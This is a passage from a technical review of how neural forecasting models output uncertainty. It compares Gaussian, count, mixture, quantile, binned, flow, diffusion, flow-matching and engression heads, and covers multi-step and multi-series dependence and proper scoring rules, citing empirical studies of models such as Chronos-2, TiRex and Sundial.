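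*Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks* (Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, 2023) keeps the Gaussian likelihood but has the network output the distribution's natural parameters, η₁ = μ/v and η₂ = −1/(2v), instead of μ and v. The slope of the loss with respect to η₁ is μ − y, so an error of 10 gives a slope of size 10 whatever the variance. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, found this form much more stable in all their experiments.

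The natural form can make predictions less accurate. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, trained networks to reproduce noise-free calculations from particle physics. The ordinary Gaussian likelihood gave the most accurate predictions and the natural form gave the least accurate, behind squared error. Bahl and colleagues suggest that the natural form is harder to train because both of its parameters must change together to correct a mean. With uniform noise of 5%, the two Gaussian forms performed alike.

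Another option is to train on the CRPS, which is strictly proper like the likelihood but has different slopes. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the size of the CRPS slope for the mean is 2Φ(|y − μ|/σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With an error of 10, this slope falls only from 1.00 at variance 1 to 0.68 at variance 100. The slope is also 0.68 for the well-fitted case in the table, so the two cases have equal slopes, as they do at β = 0.5.

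The CRPS is less sensitive to extremes than the Gaussian loss. If an outcome lies 10 standard deviations from the mean instead of 5, the squared term of the Gaussian loss rises from 12.5 to 50, while the CRPS only about doubles, from 4.4σ to 9.4σ. Training on the CRPS therefore does less to widen a forecast that is too narrow to cover rare events. The CRPS also has the units of the data, so the series with the largest values dominate the average unless developers rescale them.

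### Scores that depend on the run

A network's score depends partly on its random initial weights and on which training sample was drawn, yet researchers often report the score of a single run. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such a score is. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on six regression datasets, where the task is to predict one number from a row of features. At each of nine training sizes from 10 to 2,000 rows, they drew 50 random training sets, trained a network on each, and computed its average CRPS on a fixed test set.

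For networks that learned a variance through the Gaussian likelihood, the 50 scores spread apart at certain dataset sizes, most clearly on three of the datasets, even though more data should bring the scores closer together.

| Dataset | Training size with the widest spread | Typical gap between one run's CRPS and the 50-run average | Chance that one run is within 10% of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
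| Bike rentals in Seoul | 100 | 93.6% | 5.9% |
| Robot-arm movements | 500 | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| Electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco | 20 | 77.3% | about 0% |

Averaging five such networks left the peaks in place. A method that gets its spread from dropout had typical gaps below 20% on all three datasets. On the robot data, extra random restarts and four times as much training helped only partly. The β-weighted loss made the spread of scores shrink steadily with more data on all three datasets. This suggests that the likelihood's gradients are a cause, although Zhan and colleagues do not claim to have established the whole mechanism.

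The experiments provide little evidence about foundation models, which train on billions of values. They are more relevant to someone training a small network from scratch on one shop's records, since three years of daily sales is about 1,100 rows. A single run at that scale is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### Choosing the family

Even perfect training cannot correct for a distribution family with the wrong shape. The normal distribution is symmetric, has thin tails and extends below zero. If a normal forecast with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 is used for a product's daily unit sales, it gives a 16% chance of negative sales.

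A network that predicts a normal distribution for heavy-tailed outcomes can make some intervals too wide and others too narrow, even if its mean and variance are exactly right. Suppose outcomes follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (the number that sets how heavy its tails are). Such a network's 80% intervals then contain 89% of outcomes, while its 99% intervals contain only 98%, so twice as many outcomes fall outside as should. Deviations of more than five standard deviations occur about once in 300 cases, but under the normal forecast they would occur about once in 1.7 million. Checking only the 80% intervals would suggest that the network overstates uncertainty.

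A Student-t head can learn how heavy the tails are, but the distribution it predicts is symmetric with a single peak, so it cannot represent sales that are usually low and sometimes very high. It also gives some probability to negative values.

For counts, Salinas and colleagues used the negative binomial distribution, which gives probability only to 0, 1, 2 and so on. The network's head outputs a mean μ and a shape parameter α, and the variance is μ + αμ². In their comparison, a recurrent network with a Gaussian head did worse on sales counts than networks with a negative binomial head. The variance can never be smaller than the mean, so the distribution is too wide for very regular sales. The mean and variance together also fix the probability of zero. Suppose a shop sells about 100 tubs a day, with a variance of 100, but closes without notice on one day in ten. Its sales then have mean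 90 and variance 990, and a negative binomial with that mean and variance puts the probability of a day with no sales at one in 2.4 billion. Likelihood training would widen the distribution to account for the closures, making the forecast too vague for the days when the shop is open.

A mixture can represent this shop, with a tenth of its weight near zero and the rest around 100. For each component, the network outputs a weight and that component's own parameters. Cohen and colleagues first tried mixtures of normal distributions on measurements from computer systems, which contain extreme outliers, and found that training became numerically unstable. They switched to Student-t components and added a second loss for the error of the mean, one that grows slowly for large misses. Replacing the mixture with a single Student-t raised the loss on held-out data by 27.2%, and dropping the second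 loss raised it by 11.1%. (The ranking of such effects is more informative than the percentages, because the zero point of a log-likelihood depends on the units of the data.)

Variance can also collapse in a mixture, though in a different way. If one component is centred exactly on a training value and narrows, the density at that value grows without limit, and so does the likelihood. This happens easily when many values in the data are identical. With solar output, for example, a component centred on the night-time zeros can keep lowering the loss by narrowing, even though the daytime forecasts don't improve.

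## Networks that predict quantiles, bins or samples

A mixture of distributions is more flexible than a single family, but developers still have to choose its components. Most recent forecasters avoid that choice by predicting quantiles directly, predicting a probability for each of many bins, or generating random samples. In every case, the backbone (the body of the network) computes an internal state from the context and any covariates, which the output head uses.

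The table adds two older or smaller groups, normalizing flows and engression, to the taxonomy in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*.

| Output | Training loss | How to obtain a quantile | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles | Pinball loss | Read it off | Nothing beyond the outermost level; quantiles can cross |
| Bins | Cross-entropy | Add up probabilities from the lowest bin | Fixed range and resolution |
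| Samples | Likelihood, squared error or energy score, depending on the method | Sort the samples | Many network runs per forecast |

### Why the pinball loss gives a quantile

Let F(z) now be the true probability that the outcome is z or less, given the context. Suppose a network forecasts q for level τ, and we raise q by a tiny amount d. With probability F(q) the outcome lies below q, and the pinball loss rises by (1 − τ)d. With probability 1 − F(q) it lies above, and the loss falls by τd. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

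(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

The expected loss falls as q increases while F(q) is below τ and rises once F(q) exceeds τ, so it is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. This holds for any distribution shape. For example, if a shop sells nothing on 30% of days, the best forecasts of the 0.1 and 0.2 quantiles are both zero.

The same formula explains why extreme quantiles are hard to learn. Near the correct value, the slope of the expected loss changes at a rate equal to the probability density there, which is low in the tails. For a standard normal outcome, missing the 0.99 quantile by 0.1 raises the expected loss by about a fifteenth as much as missing the median by 0.1. If we estimate fixed quantiles from 1,000 independent outcomes, the typical error is 0.04 standard deviations at the median, 0.05 at level 0.9 and 0.12 at level 0.99.

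### Networks with quantile heads

MQ-RNN, a recurrent network from 2017, predicts the quantiles for every step of the horizon at once, so unlike DeepAR it does not have to feed sampled values back in. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, published in 2021, predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at each step. It accepts covariates known only for the past as well as those whose future values are known.

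Among current models, Chronos-2 produces its forecast in four steps:

1. It subtracts the context's mean μ from each value, divides by the context's standard deviation σ, and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that compresses large values much as a logarithm does.
2. It cuts the series into patches, short blocks of consecutive values, and passes them through the transformer.
3. The head outputs 21 numbers for each future step, one for each level from 0.01 to 0.99.
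4. It reverses the scaling, so an output z becomes μ + σ·sinh(z).

The last step is valid because an increasing function preserves the order of the data, so if 90% of outcomes lie below z, 90% of the rescaled outcomes lie below the rescaled z. The same does not hold for a mean, since the rescaled mean is generally not the mean of the rescaled outcomes. However, the transformation magnifies errors far from the centre. An error of 0.1 on the compressed scale becomes about 0.1σ near the context's mean but a full σ when the forecast lies 10σ away. Podest and colleagues therefore clip TiRex-2's outputs before reversing the scaling, which suppresses implausibly large values. They also apply the pinball loss at every output step along the series instead of only over the horizon, so each training series gives the model many more errors to learn from.

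### Crossing quantiles

Predicted quantiles can cross because the pinball loss does not force them into the right order. A network might predict a 0.8 quantile of 118 tubs and a 0.9 quantile of 115, which would give demand between 115 and 118 a probability of −10%. To prevent or correct this, Besher and colleagues list penalties for crossing during training, sorting afterwards, and architectures that cannot produce a crossing. One such architecture predicts the lowest quantile and then adds non-negative steps to get the others.

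Sorting the quantiles takes less computation than any other repair, and it never increases the total pinball loss. Swapping two crossed quantiles lowers the sum of their losses by the difference between their levels times the size of the crossing, whatever the outcome. Here the reduction is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. If demand is 116, the two losses add up to 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 before sorting and 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 after. Sorting only reorders the forecasts, so if 118 is too low for the 0.9 quantile, the sorted forecast is still too low.

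### The missing tails

The usual nine quantile levels, 0.1 to 0.9, leave out the lowest and highest tenths of the predictive distribution. Estimating a more extreme quantile requires assuming a shape for the tail, and the nine predicted quantiles provide little evidence about which shape is right.

Suppose the median forecast for the ice cream shop is 100 tubs and the 0.9 quantile is 120. The table compares a normal distribution and a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, both scaled to match those two numbers.

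| Level | Normal | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 113 | 112 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.99 | 136 | 155 |
| 0.999 | 148 | 225 |

The two distributions differ by less than 1.2 tubs at all nine levels, but the stock needed to cover a once-in-a-thousand day differs greatly between them. Chronos-2 predicts quantiles at levels 0.01 and 0.99, which narrows this gap but leaves the outermost 1% on each side unspecified. For flood risk, Pasche and Engelke (2024) modelled the tail with a generalized Pareto distribution, which extreme value theory supplies for outcomes beyond a high threshold. Their recurrent network predicts both a high quantile and the shape of the tail above it.

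Other designs return a quantile for any level a user requests. In a spline quantile function, which Gasthaus and colleagues proposed in 2019, the network outputs the corner points of an increasing curve that maps levels to values, so its quantiles cannot cross. An implicit quantile network takes the level as an input and is trained on levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. Since the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels, this amounts to training on the CRPS. But only 2% of the random levels fall below 0.01 or above 0.99, and the loss is nearly flat at those levels, so the predicted 0.999 quantile may be based on little data.

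### Bins

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) treats forecasting as a language task. It divides each value by the mean absolute value of the context and replaces the result with the number of the bin it falls into. A standard language model then assigns a probability to every possible next bin, as it would to every possible next word. The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the bin that occurred. This loss is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones.

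Bins can represent almost any distribution shape. The shop that closes without notice on one day in ten is hard to model with a negative binomial distribution, but a binned forecast can put 10% of the probability in the bin at zero and the rest in bins around 100.

Cross-entropy ignores the distance between bins. Suppose demand falls in bin 2,000 and two forecasts each gave that bin 1%. The first put the remaining 99% on bin 2,001, and the second put it on bin 4,000. Both have a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, although the first is almost right. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours. *Improving Significant Wave Height Prediction Using Chronos Models* (2025) suggests that a loss accounting for the order of the bins would be more appropriate.

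The bins are equally wide and cover the range from −15s to 15s, as *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) explains. With roughly 4,000 bins, each is about 0.0073s wide. For a shop that averages 100 tubs, that is 0.7 tubs, which is fine enough. Two kinds of series fare worse:

- Air pressure averages about 1,013 hectopascals, so a bin is more than 7 hectopascals wide. Many day-to-day changes in pressure are smaller than that and disappear.
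- A spare part that sells 20 units on one day in twenty averages 1 unit a day, so the highest value the network can forecast is 15. It also reads the past sales of 20 as 15.

The upper limit also rules out forecasts of strong growth, as Ansari and colleagues acknowledge. In finance, *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) attributes part of the error of Chronos and Chronos-2 on volatile days to extreme returns that fall into a few boundary bins. That can be only a small part of the explanation. Chronos's bins are equally wide across their range, so only returns more than 15 times the average size lose detail. Chronos-2 predicts quantiles and has no output bins.

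A hierarchy of bins gives finer resolution without a huge number of outputs. C2FAR, a 2022 method that Besher and colleagues describe, first predicts a coarse bin and then a finer bin within it. Two levels of 64 bins give 4,096 fine bins from 128 outputs. Pareto tails at the ends let the forecast cover an unlimited range. However, the levels have to run one after another.

TabPFN-TS turns each time step into a row of a table, with columns for the date, seasonal patterns and known covariates, and predicts the missing target values with a network pretrained on synthetic tables. Its output head produces a "bar distribution", which spreads each bin's probability evenly across the bin. Quantiles can therefore fall anywhere inside a bin, and a user can calculate them without sampling.

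### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow turns random noise into a forecast through a chain of reversible steps. The most common step, an affine coupling layer, leaves some of the values unchanged and uses them to shift and stretch the others. For a weekend forecast, one layer could keep Saturday's value and compute

Sunday = t(Saturday) + s(Saturday) × z

where z is the incoming value for Sunday, and t and s are neural networks that also receive the context. To run the layer backwards, subtract t and divide by s, which never requires inverting the networks themselves. The next layer keeps Sunday and changes Saturday.

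Because every step is reversible, a flow gives the exact probability density of any outcome. Training runs the observed outcome y back through the chain to its noise value f(y) and maximises

p(y) = (density of the noise at f(y)) × |det ∂f/∂y|

The determinant corrects the density for stretching. In the Sunday layer it is 1/s, because doubling the spread halves the density. One forecasting model of this kind combines a flow with a transformer that summarises the history.

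Reversibility limits the choice of architecture, and the determinants take a lot of computation when a forecast covers many values. A flow also produces a smooth density, so it cannot assign a positive probability to exactly zero sales. If zeros are common in the training data, the likelihood at zero can grow without limit, as it can in a mixture.

### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training it takes a real outcome y and random noise ε and mixes them:

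x = √a · y + √(1 − a) · ε

As a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a fixed number of steps, x changes from almost pure data to almost pure noise. The network estimates ε from x, the step number and a summary of the context, and the loss is the squared error of that estimate.

To forecast, the model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. Suppose that at one step a = 0.5, the current value is 1.2, and the network estimates the noise at 0.8. The implied clean outcome is (1.2 − 0.71 × 0.8) / 0.71 = 0.90. The sampler moves only part of the way there, to about 1.15 if the matching training step added noise with variance 0.1. It then adds a little fresh noise and runs the network again for the next step. Different random draws lead to different final values, and their spread is the forecast's uncertainty.

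TimeGrad (2021), the first forecaster of this kind, runs the whole denoising procedure separately for each future time step. A 24-hour forecast with 100 sample paths and 100 denoising steps needs 24 × 100 × 100 = 240,000 evaluations of the denoising network. CSDI (2021), designed to fill gaps in time series, treats the future as another gap and denoises all future time steps together. This reduces the number of evaluations to 10,000, although each one is larger. Later models reduce the computation further by using samplers that skip denoising steps or by running the diffusion on a compressed version of the series.

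Flow matching replaces the noisy route with a straight line. Each training step draws a noise value and a real outcome, picks a random point on the line between them, and trains the network to predict the direction and distance from the noise to the outcome. If the noise is −0.5 and the outcome is 1.5, the target is 2.0 everywhere on that line. Many lines pass through the same point, so the network learns the average target there. To generate a sample, the model starts from new noise and moves in small steps along the predicted direction.

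Taking too few sampling steps makes the forecast too narrow. At the start, the value is pure noise and contains no information about the outcome, so the best the network can do is move each sample toward the average outcome. A single full step would move every sample to that average, leaving no spread. For a standard normal outcome and a perfectly trained network, 2 equal steps give half the correct standard deviation, 4 give 72% and 10 give 88%. With 10 steps, the 80% interval covers only 74% of outcomes.

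Sundial uses flow matching and is overconfident, with its 80% intervals measured at 40% coverage. Step error also makes intervals too narrow, but in this example even 2 steps would give 48% coverage. Sundial computes its summary of the context once and reuses it for every sample, which saves much of the computation.

### What sampling costs

The number of samples also limits precision. With 100 samples, the estimated 0.9 quantile typically has a true level between 0.87 and 0.93. For the 0.99 quantile, only about one sample lies above the correct value, so the estimate depends on one or two draws.

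The Chronos-2 paper lists the median runtime per task on fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. The skill scores compare a model's quantile loss with that of a forecast that repeats the last season.

| Model | Output | Skill score | Median runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | quantiles | 47.3% | 3.6 |
| TiRex | quantiles | 42.6% | 1.4 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | quantiles | 42.3% | 16.9 |
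| Toto 1.0 | Student-t mixture, sampled paths | 40.7% | 90.7 |
| TabPFN-TS | bins | 39.6% | 305.5 |
| Sundial | flow-matching samples | 33.4% | 35.6 |

The output type explains only part of these differences in speed, because the models also differ in size and architecture. TabPFN-TS is the slowest even though it does not sample, and TimesFM-2.5 takes 12 times as long as TiRex even though both return quantiles.

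### Engression

Engression is a simpler way to generate samples. It adds random noise to the network's inputs, so each run gives a different forecast, and trains the network with the energy score. For M runs with forecasts Ŷ₁ to Ŷ_M and the actual outcome Y, the loss is

(1/M) Σ ‖Ŷᵢ − Y‖ − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ ‖Ŷᵢ − Ŷⱼ‖

where the second sum covers all ordered pairs of runs. For a single number this is the sample version of the CRPS, and its credit for spread keeps the forecasts from all becoming the same.

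Developers usually train with only two runs. When the target is a single number, the loss is zero if the outcome lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. A very wide predictive distribution is still penalized, because the two runs are independent and often land far from the outcome on the same side.

In *EngressionTS*, Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026) released software that adds engression to existing forecasting networks. They tested 11 architectures on hourly solar output, electricity use and road traffic, with 24 hours of context and a 24-hour horizon. Each network used two noisy runs in training and 100 in forecasting. They compared engression with Gaussian heads, quantile heads and two methods that correct intervals after training. Engression had the lowest CRPS for 7 of the 11 architectures on solar output, 8 on electricity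 and 5 on traffic.

However, the intervals were much too narrow. Over the 33 combinations of architecture and dataset, the 95% intervals had a median coverage of 73%, and only two combinations reached 90%. On the electricity data, TSMixer had a CRPS of 0.025 with engression and 0.045 with a Gaussian head, but its engression intervals covered 49% of outcomes, compared with 95% for its Gaussian intervals. The coverage figures do not support Tomar and colleagues' description of the method as balancing calibration and sharpness. The better CRPS probably reflects more accurate central forecasts and narrower distributions. A user who needs reliable 95% intervals would have to widen them.

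### Swapping the head on a frozen backbone

Comparing finished models cannot show how much the head matters, because the models also differ in training data, size and architecture. Adler and colleagues isolated the head with a swap experiment. They took the five foundation models from their calibration study, froze the backbones, and stored the internal states that these produced. They then trained four new heads on the stored states of each model:

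- a quantile head
- a Gaussian head
- a Student-t head
- a mixture of a Gaussian, a Student-t, a log-normal and a Laplace distribution

The training data were random blends of existing time series, unrelated to the six test datasets. The new quantile heads served as a control. They forecast as well as the original heads, which shows that the training procedure did not make the forecasts worse.

The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had very similar calibration errors on all six datasets. The Gaussian heads were consistently underconfident and usually had higher calibration error. Accuracy hardly depended on the head, though the Gaussian was occasionally slightly worse.

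Adler and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian shape is too rigid. In support of this, a mixture of five Gaussians and a mixture of five Student-t distributions were both about as well calibrated as the other flexible heads. Since the mixture of Gaussians uses the same kind of component as the failing Gaussian head, the single fixed shape is the likely cause. The direction of the error is also consistent with this explanation, because when outcomes have heavy tails, a normal distribution with the correct variance is too wide in the middle, where the levels from 0.1 to 0.9 lie.

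The test covered only those levels. At the 99% level, the same Gaussian heads could be overconfident, and the Student-t, mixture and quantile heads could differ from one another. Such differences may explain why Cohen and colleagues found a clear advantage for a mixture over a single Student-t in Toto 1.0. They scored the networks by likelihood, which depends on the density the network gives every outcome, including outcomes far in the tails.

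The experiment therefore shows that, once a good backbone exists, any reasonably flexible head can give well-calibrated central intervals. The choice of head may still matter during pretraining, because developers had pretrained all five backbones with quantile heads, so the stored states already reflected training with the pinball loss. A backbone trained from the start with a Gaussian likelihood might fit hard cases poorly, as Seitzer and colleagues found, and a new head could not restore information missing from the states. The experiment also included no binned, diffusion or flow-matching heads, so it cannot show whether the poor calibration of Chronos-T5 and Sundial comes from their heads or from the rest of their training.

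The head and its loss can matter a great deal when researchers train a whole network from scratch. In the *EngressionTS* experiments, quantile heads had a lower CRPS than Gaussian heads in 24 of the 33 combinations. For TiDE, a simple feed-forward network, the CRPS on electricity was 0.222 with a Gaussian head, 0.043 with quantiles and 0.028 with engression. Tomar and colleagues varied the random seed only for forecasting, not for training, so individual gaps may partly reflect random variation between training runs.

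## Uncertainty over many steps and many series at once

Most of the output heads described so far return a separate distribution for each future step of one series, but many decisions depend on several steps or several series together. For example, the price of a baseload electricity contract is the average of the day's 24 hourly prices (*Forecast combination under temporal constraints*, 2026), so its buyer needs a distribution for the whole day.

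### Why hourly intervals do not give a daily interval

Suppose a network forecasts electricity demand for each hour of tomorrow, and its hourly errors are normal with standard deviation 1, exactly as it states. The error of the day's total is the sum of the 24 hourly errors, and its variance is

Var(total) = Σᵢ Σⱼ ρ(i, j)

where ρ(i, j) is the correlation between the errors of hours i and j. The hourly forecasts do not contain these correlations.

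| Relation between hourly errors | Standard deviation of the total | 80% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.9 | ±6.3 |
| Correlation 0.9 one hour apart, 0.81 two hours apart, and so on | 17.0 | ±21.8 |
| Identical | 24 | ±30.8 |

In every row, the 80% interval for each hour is ±1.28 and has perfect coverage. Adding up the upper ends of the 24 hourly intervals gives 30.8, which is the correct upper end for the daily total only if the errors are identical. If the middle row is true, the summed interval contains 93% of daily totals instead of 80%, and an interval that assumes independence contains only 29%. Only the mean is unaffected, because the mean of a total always equals the sum of the means.

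Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) proved in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that infinitely many joint distributions share the same per-step distributions but give different probabilities for events that involve several steps. One of their examples is a risk manager who needs the probability that a portfolio loses more than 5% over five days. That probability depends on whether daily losses tend to cluster or are offset by gains on other days.

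Positive dependence between hourly errors makes an extreme daily total more likely but an extreme peak less likely. The chance that demand exceeds its forecast by more than 2 standard deviations in at least one hour of the day is 42% if the hourly errors are independent, but 2.3% if they are identical. A grid operator who wrongly assumed independence would hold too much reserve for the peak hour and buy too little fuel for days when total demand is unusually high.

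A band meant to contain the whole day's path has the same difficulty. If errors are independent across hours, all 24 hourly 80% intervals contain the actual values on only 0.5% of days. Bonferroni's correction guarantees that a band contains the whole path at least 95% of the time under any dependence between hours, provided the hourly distributions are correct. It splits the allowed 5% failure rate equally among the hours, so each hour needs an interval of about 99.8%, far outside the range of the usual nine quantile levels.

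The calibration errors reported so far do not cover totals, peaks or whole-day bands. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* measures only the distribution at each step, because that is the only output all model families share.

### Forecasting beyond the model's own horizon

Many networks can forecast only a limited number of steps in one run. In the versions that Adler and colleagues tested, the limit was 64 steps for Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0 and 128 for TimesFM. To forecast further, these networks work autoregressively, running again with their own forecasts treated as observations. There are three common ways to do this, and direct forecasting avoids it.

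| Method | What the network reads when it forecasts later steps | Forecasts computed for each later step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding back the median | Observations, then the median forecast | 1 | Chronos-Bolt |
| Branching by quantile | Nine contexts, each extended with the forecast at one quantile level | 9 | Moirai 2.0 |
| Sampling trajectories | Many contexts, each extended with random draws from the forecast | 100 in Adler and colleagues' tests | Toto 1.0 |
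| Direct multi-step output | Observations only | 1 | TiRex, YingLong |

In the branching method, each of the nine contexts yields nine quantiles, so every step has 81 values. The method sorts these values and keeps nine of their quantiles.

Feeding a network's median forecast back in as input, to forecast past its horizon, discards the uncertainty accumulated so far. In a random walk, a series changes at each step by an independent normal amount. If that amount has standard deviation 1, the correct standard deviation after h steps is √h. A perfect network with a 64-step horizon predicts a standard deviation of 8 at step 64. Its median is then used as if it were an observed value, so the predicted standard deviation falls to 1 at step 65, and the 80% interval covers only 13% of outcomes. At step 256 the predicted standard deviation is 8 instead of 16, and coverage is 48%. With a 16-step horizon,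 coverage at step 256 would be 25%.

Branching loses less of the forecast's spread, but it still loses some. For a normal forecast, the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 have only 60% of the forecast's variance, because they leave out the lowest and highest tenths of the distribution. Every restart therefore passes on too little spread, and a model that forecasts fewer steps at a time needs more restarts.

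Adler and colleagues made 256-step forecasts with Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0, varied the number of steps each network produced per run, and compared branching with sampled trajectories. All the autoregressive forecasts were overconfident, more so when the network produced fewer steps per run. When branching forecasts used 16 or 32 steps per run, the centred calibration error was often above 0.15, so intervals that should have contained an average of 50% of outcomes contained less than 35%. Trajectories were generally better calibrated than branching at the same number of steps per run, but took about eleven times as much computation.

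TiRex and YingLong, which forecast all 256 steps directly, tended to be even better calibrated and were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. The evidence for the effect of the horizon is stronger, since it comes from changing one setting within the same network. The evidence that direct forecasting is better comes from comparing different networks on the four datasets that were long enough for the test.

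Autoregression also makes the centre of the forecast less accurate. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) compares networks that take their own predictions as input with networks that are given the true values at each stage, and the gap in error between them grows with the number of stages.

A line through the medians is also smoother than any path the series would really take, as Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out. A network given such a line as history is working from a series calmer than the real one. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PathFM*, examined very long forecasts of 135 simulated chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow until no forecast can follow the true path. A good forecast should still visit the right range of values, so they continued each system for 4,096 steps and measured the distance between the values the forecast visited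 and those of the true system.

After further training on chaotic data, Chronos-2, which predicts quantiles, had a distance of 9.69, and the original Chronos, which samples, had a distance of 0.41. The distance was 0.25 for PathFM, a flow-matching model that generates complete paths, and 0.05 for held-out true data. Chronos-2 was still more accurate than Chronos step by step, and better on two of the four long-run measures, so step-by-step accuracy is a poor guide to whether a long path stays realistic.

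### Building sample paths with a copula

Direct forecasting keeps each step's distribution accurate but doesn't produce paths, and sampling trajectories to get them takes a lot of computation. A copula can add the missing dependence between steps afterwards. It is a joint distribution whose individual variables are all uniform between 0 and 1. Sklar's theorem of 1959 shows that any joint distribution splits into the distributions of its individual variables and a copula that links them.

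Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, generate each path in three steps:

1. Draw one standard normal number z for every future step, with correlation ρ^|i−j| between steps i and j.
2. Convert each number into a quantile level, u = Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
3. Take the network's forecast for that step at level u.

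With ρ = 0.8, the draws for the ice cream shop might be 1.0 for Saturday and 0.5 for Sunday, which correspond to levels 0.84 and 0.69. The path then takes Saturday's 0.84 quantile and Sunday's 0.69 quantile. Because the draws are positively correlated, a busy Saturday tends to be followed by a busy Sunday. Since u is uniform, each day's demand still follows the network's forecast for that day. The normal distribution determines only the dependence between days, so the forecasts can have any shape. The method interpolates between the nine predicted quantiles and assumes exponential tails beyond them.

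Baron and colleagues set ρ to the correlation between consecutive values in the series' own history, so the method needs no training. They compared it with autoregressive sampling on public collections of business, economic and tourism series, using TimesFM, TiRex and a small Chronos-Bolt. On a collection of 4,227 daily series with a 14-day horizon, the copula was 3.7 times as fast as sampling for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times for TiRex and 100 times for TimesFM. Its correlations between steps were about as realistic as those in the sampled trajectories, or more so.

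The copula often had a better CRPS than autoregressive sampling at individual steps too, especially late in the horizon. It draws on the network's direct forecasts, while in autoregressive sampling an early mistake distorts the rest of the trajectory. On one steadily rising series, some of the autoregressive trajectories stopped rising and others suddenly grew exponentially.

The weak point is that ρ measures how alike consecutive values are, while the spread of a total depends on how alike consecutive forecast errors are. If sales rise steadily with independent daily noise, consecutive values have a correlation near 1, but a network that has learned the trend makes nearly independent errors. In this case the copula would greatly overstate the uncertainty of a total. Baron and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the copula's parameters from the history, which improved the paths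 further.

### Many series at once

A utility that serves 370 customers cares about their combined demand, and weak correlations between customers' forecast errors can greatly increase the error of the total. If each customer's forecast error has standard deviation 1 and the errors are independent, the error of the sum has standard deviation 19. If every pair of errors has a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation is 118.

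A full covariance matrix for 370 series has 370 × 371 / 2 = 68,635 free entries, and a network that forecasts it must produce all of them at each time step. Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes*, replaced it with a simpler form:

Σ = D + V Vᵀ

D is a diagonal matrix with one variance per series, and V is a matrix with one row per series and r columns. With r = 10, the paper's value, 370 series need 370 + 3,700 = 4,070 parameters. This treats each series as a weighted sum of ten shared influences plus its own independent noise. In electricity demand, for example, one shared influence might act like a heatwave, with a large weight for customers who have air conditioning. The covariance of two series is the sum, over the ten influences, of the products of their weights. The likelihood also takes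 much less computation, because the work grows in proportion to the number of series instead of its cube.

At each step, a small recurrent network with the same weights for every series computes each series' row of V and entry of D, so the correlations can change with the time of day. Training on random groups of 20 series at a time is enough. For 963 traffic sensors, the network had 44,000 parameters, while a network that read all the sensors together had 1.1 million with a low-rank covariance and 38 million with a full one.

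Across six datasets, the next best method's CRPS for the sum of all series was on average 1.4 times that of Salinas and colleagues' network. That method assumed independent noise across series. For individual series, the next best method was a different one, and the ratio was only 1.1. We would expect this pattern if the gain came largely from modeling dependence between series, although the methods also differed in architecture and in how they rescaled the data. On the electricity data, increasing the rank, which is the number of shared influences, improved the likelihood on test data only up to a rank of 32 or 64, and higher ranks made it worse.

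A joint forecast for 370 customers over 24 hours has 8,880 values, and its full covariance matrix would have 39 million distinct entries. A common shortcut multiplies two smaller tables, one for customers and one for hours, so that the correlation between customer A at 9:00 and customer B at 11:00 is the correlation between A and B times the correlation between values two hours apart. This rules out patterns in which one series leads another, such as an upstream river gauge that is more closely related to the downstream gauge's reading some hours later than to its current one.

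### Scores for joint forecasts and their blind spots

Judging paths requires a score that depends on the links between values. The energy score, which engression uses for training, extends the CRPS to a whole path or a whole set of series:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the actual path, X and X′ are paths drawn independently from the forecast, and ‖ ‖ is the Euclidean distance between two paths treated as vectors. The energy score is strictly proper.

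The variogram score compares differences between pairs of values:

VS = Σᵢ Σⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p )²

with p usually 0.5. It is proper but not strictly proper, as Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, explain, so some wrong forecasts score as well as the true one.

Suppose two hours always have the same demand, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The expected energy score is 0.798 for the correct forecast and 0.857 for one that treats the hours as independent, a difference of only 7% even though the second forecast misses a perfect correlation entirely. The variogram score separates them clearly, giving 0 to the correct forecast and 0.96 to the independent one, counting the pair once. But it also gives 0 to the correct forecast shifted up by 10 units in both hours, because it uses only the differences between values.

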